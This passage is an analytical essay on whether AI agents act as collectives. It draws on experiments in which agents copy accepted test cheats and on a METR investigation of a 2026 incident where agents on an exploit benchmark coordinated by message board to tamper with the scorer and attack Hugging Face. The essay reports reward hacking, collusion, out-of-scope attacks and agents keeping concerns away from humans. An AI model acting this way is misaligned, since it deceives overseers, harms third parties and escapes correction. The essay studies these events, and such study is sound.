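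The model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Teammates therefore respond alike to what they see because they are copies, and the shared record helps determine how they respond. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

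Vaid interprets the results as social influence, in which an accepted cheat shows agents what the group tolerates. Some of the numbers also fit a less social explanation, in which agents learn from the record that the cheat works and that the system allows it, without caring what their group thinks. All 84 agents copied the accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 still did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so most of the effect didn't require a teammate. Agents working alone also cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a single sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

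The tendency to cheat mostly didn't pass to new agents, whereas a group's goal, such as a company's sales target, survives a change of staff. Within the same conversation, an agent that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

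The experiments also help explain why DeepMind's objectors had such a hard time. When the record hadn't yet labeled the cheat, only 20% of agents cheated after reading an honest teammate's warning. When the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with one added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An objector who could change the official record would therefore have had some advantage over one who could only complain, though most agents would still have cheated.

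Cheating could also spread through large populations. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on one programming problem, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test, the percentages are a poor guide to how often cheating would spread elsewhere.

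### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages where other agents would find them.

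The best evidence about what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident. METR warns that Sol may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

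The organization formed within days. About ten hours after the main message board started, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes. The newcomer reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

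**A false shared representation** guided much of this work. The agents had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, but OpenAI had set up no such check. The founder passed the belief on to the newcomer, and hundreds of agents spent several days working on a problem that didn't exist. A traffic jam is different, because no belief held by the traffic as a whole misdirects the drivers.

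METR infers from the messages and the agents' reasoning that the agents had **a shared goal** of finding a general way to trick or tamper with the scorer, which would help every agent with an impossible task. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of that search. The agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked, and this seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the "collective". The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully.

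Agents sometimes managed to **repair disagreements**. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared projects, and many projects had a designated owner. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no answer and went ahead. Agents also sometimes overwrote others' work despite a HOLD.

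Agents commonly tried new routes when blocked. The coordinator had them pursue several approaches to the same goal at once, and when the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising, hundreds of agents moved over from other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running simultaneously, probably because something external had shut them down. These included all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but by the next day a different agent was coordinating others, and the remaining agents returned to one of their earlier projects.

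### A collective or many helpful individuals

We can explain much of the July incident as joint action. An agent with an impossible task had its own reason to want a general cheat, and it could expect others to share what they found. Bratman's interlocking intentions would then explain how the agents divided the work, without assuming a group agent in addition to them. Strikers divide work in a similar way when they organize pickets and a kitchen.

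The agents' sacrifices are hard to explain as joint action in which each agent pursued its own score. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, and the results could help only the others. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents that had little budget left. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective". When it later tried to postpone the experiment, it received a message urging it to honor its commitment because the results might "save hundreds". It seems to have decided to go through with the experiment.

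Such cases are weaker evidence than they look. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it still hoped to pass. An agent that talks about a collective may also just be repeating a word it read on the board.

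The agents treated the board as an authority. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but first asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (deceiving people to get access), and the first one obeyed. Very few agents considered alerting a human to the attack and none did, though some reported their concerns to the board. Employees treat their company in much the same way when they take a problem to a manager rather than to the police.

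This still falls short of group agency by Pettit's standard, because the agents made promises to one another but the collective made none to outsiders, and no agent had the authority to speak for it. The case for group agency is much stronger under List's less demanding conditions. For about four days, the agents on the board had a shared picture of their situation, a common goal, and ways to assign work and sometimes settle conflicts. The evidence supports calling them a loose and short-lived group agent with respect to beating the scorer, but not attributing any wider ambition to them, such as gaining power over OpenAI or Hugging Face.

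### Copies and training

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model at OpenAI, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Their near-unanimous decision to join is therefore less striking than if 480 people had each independently decided that a conspiracy was worth joining. Since the copies of the internal model read the same messages, their agreement may show only how that model responds to those messages.

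Some details fit this explanation well. Agents quickly understood messages that seem too cryptic for a stranger to follow, and METR suggests this was because the writer and reader were the same or similar models with similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have invented the personal mailbox separately, within hours of each other.

Copies can still act differently. These agents took on different roles partly because they arrived at different times with different tasks and budgets. A few also had scruples that others lacked. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, while another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". The second agent's reasoning resembles the conformity of the 50-agent populations, except that here the agents could say why they followed the majority.

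OpenAI had also trained some of its models to cooperate. The company says it intends most agents to stay isolated during training and testing, but in a fraction of cases it lets models delegate work to other agents, and those agents can then communicate. In interviews reported by Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described training models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to reach objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them.

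That last remark suggests that copying alone doesn't explain the attack, because the earlier models also came in identical copies and still preferred to work by themselves. But Brown attributed the change mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, so we can't attribute all of it to the new training. METR mentions the training as a possible reason agents accepted assignments from strangers, but investigating this was outside the scope of the inquiry.

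Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, agents given impossible tasks had already left notes during training in May, before the attack. OpenAI had thus encouraged models to cooperate in some settings and had seen unsanctioned cooperation in others, but nobody had planned the collective that formed in July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

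### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recreating the situation in a sealed simulation, with harmless targets and a message board that the agents can discover. OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the July activity, so the researchers would have to use a related model.

| Explanation | What researchers could change | Result that would support it |
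|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Replace half the agents with another developer's equally capable model | Coordination breaks down, or each model works only with its own copies |
| Multi-agent training | Use a version of the model that never had this training | Agents read the board but mostly go on working alone |
| Joint action for individual benefit | Convince some agents that they have already passed their own tasks | Those agents stop contributing |
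| Group agent | Remove a few coordinators while their projects are under way | Other agents take over the posts and pursue the same goal |

More than one of these results could turn up, since a group agent might consist of copies that developers trained to cooperate. In the third experiment, an agent that keeps contributing after it has passed may also be serving a collective goal or may just like helping whoever writes to it. To tell these apart, researchers could have a stranger on the board ask for help with something that doesn't serve the common project. A generally helpful agent would agree, while one committed to the project would put the project first.

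The shutdown on 12 July resembled the fourth experiment, but it removed so many agents at once that the drop in activity proves little. A company would also struggle if most of its managers and staff disappeared overnight. Removing three coordinators out of eleven would be more informative.

The false belief about the scorer suggests another experiment. Researchers could give one ordinary agent proof that nobody checks the transcripts, then watch the board. If each agent examines the proof and changes its own plans, the population is probably many similar individuals. If the coordinators cancel their projects, and agents that have never seen the proof stop work because the position on the board has changed, then that position functions in the group as a belief does in a single agent.
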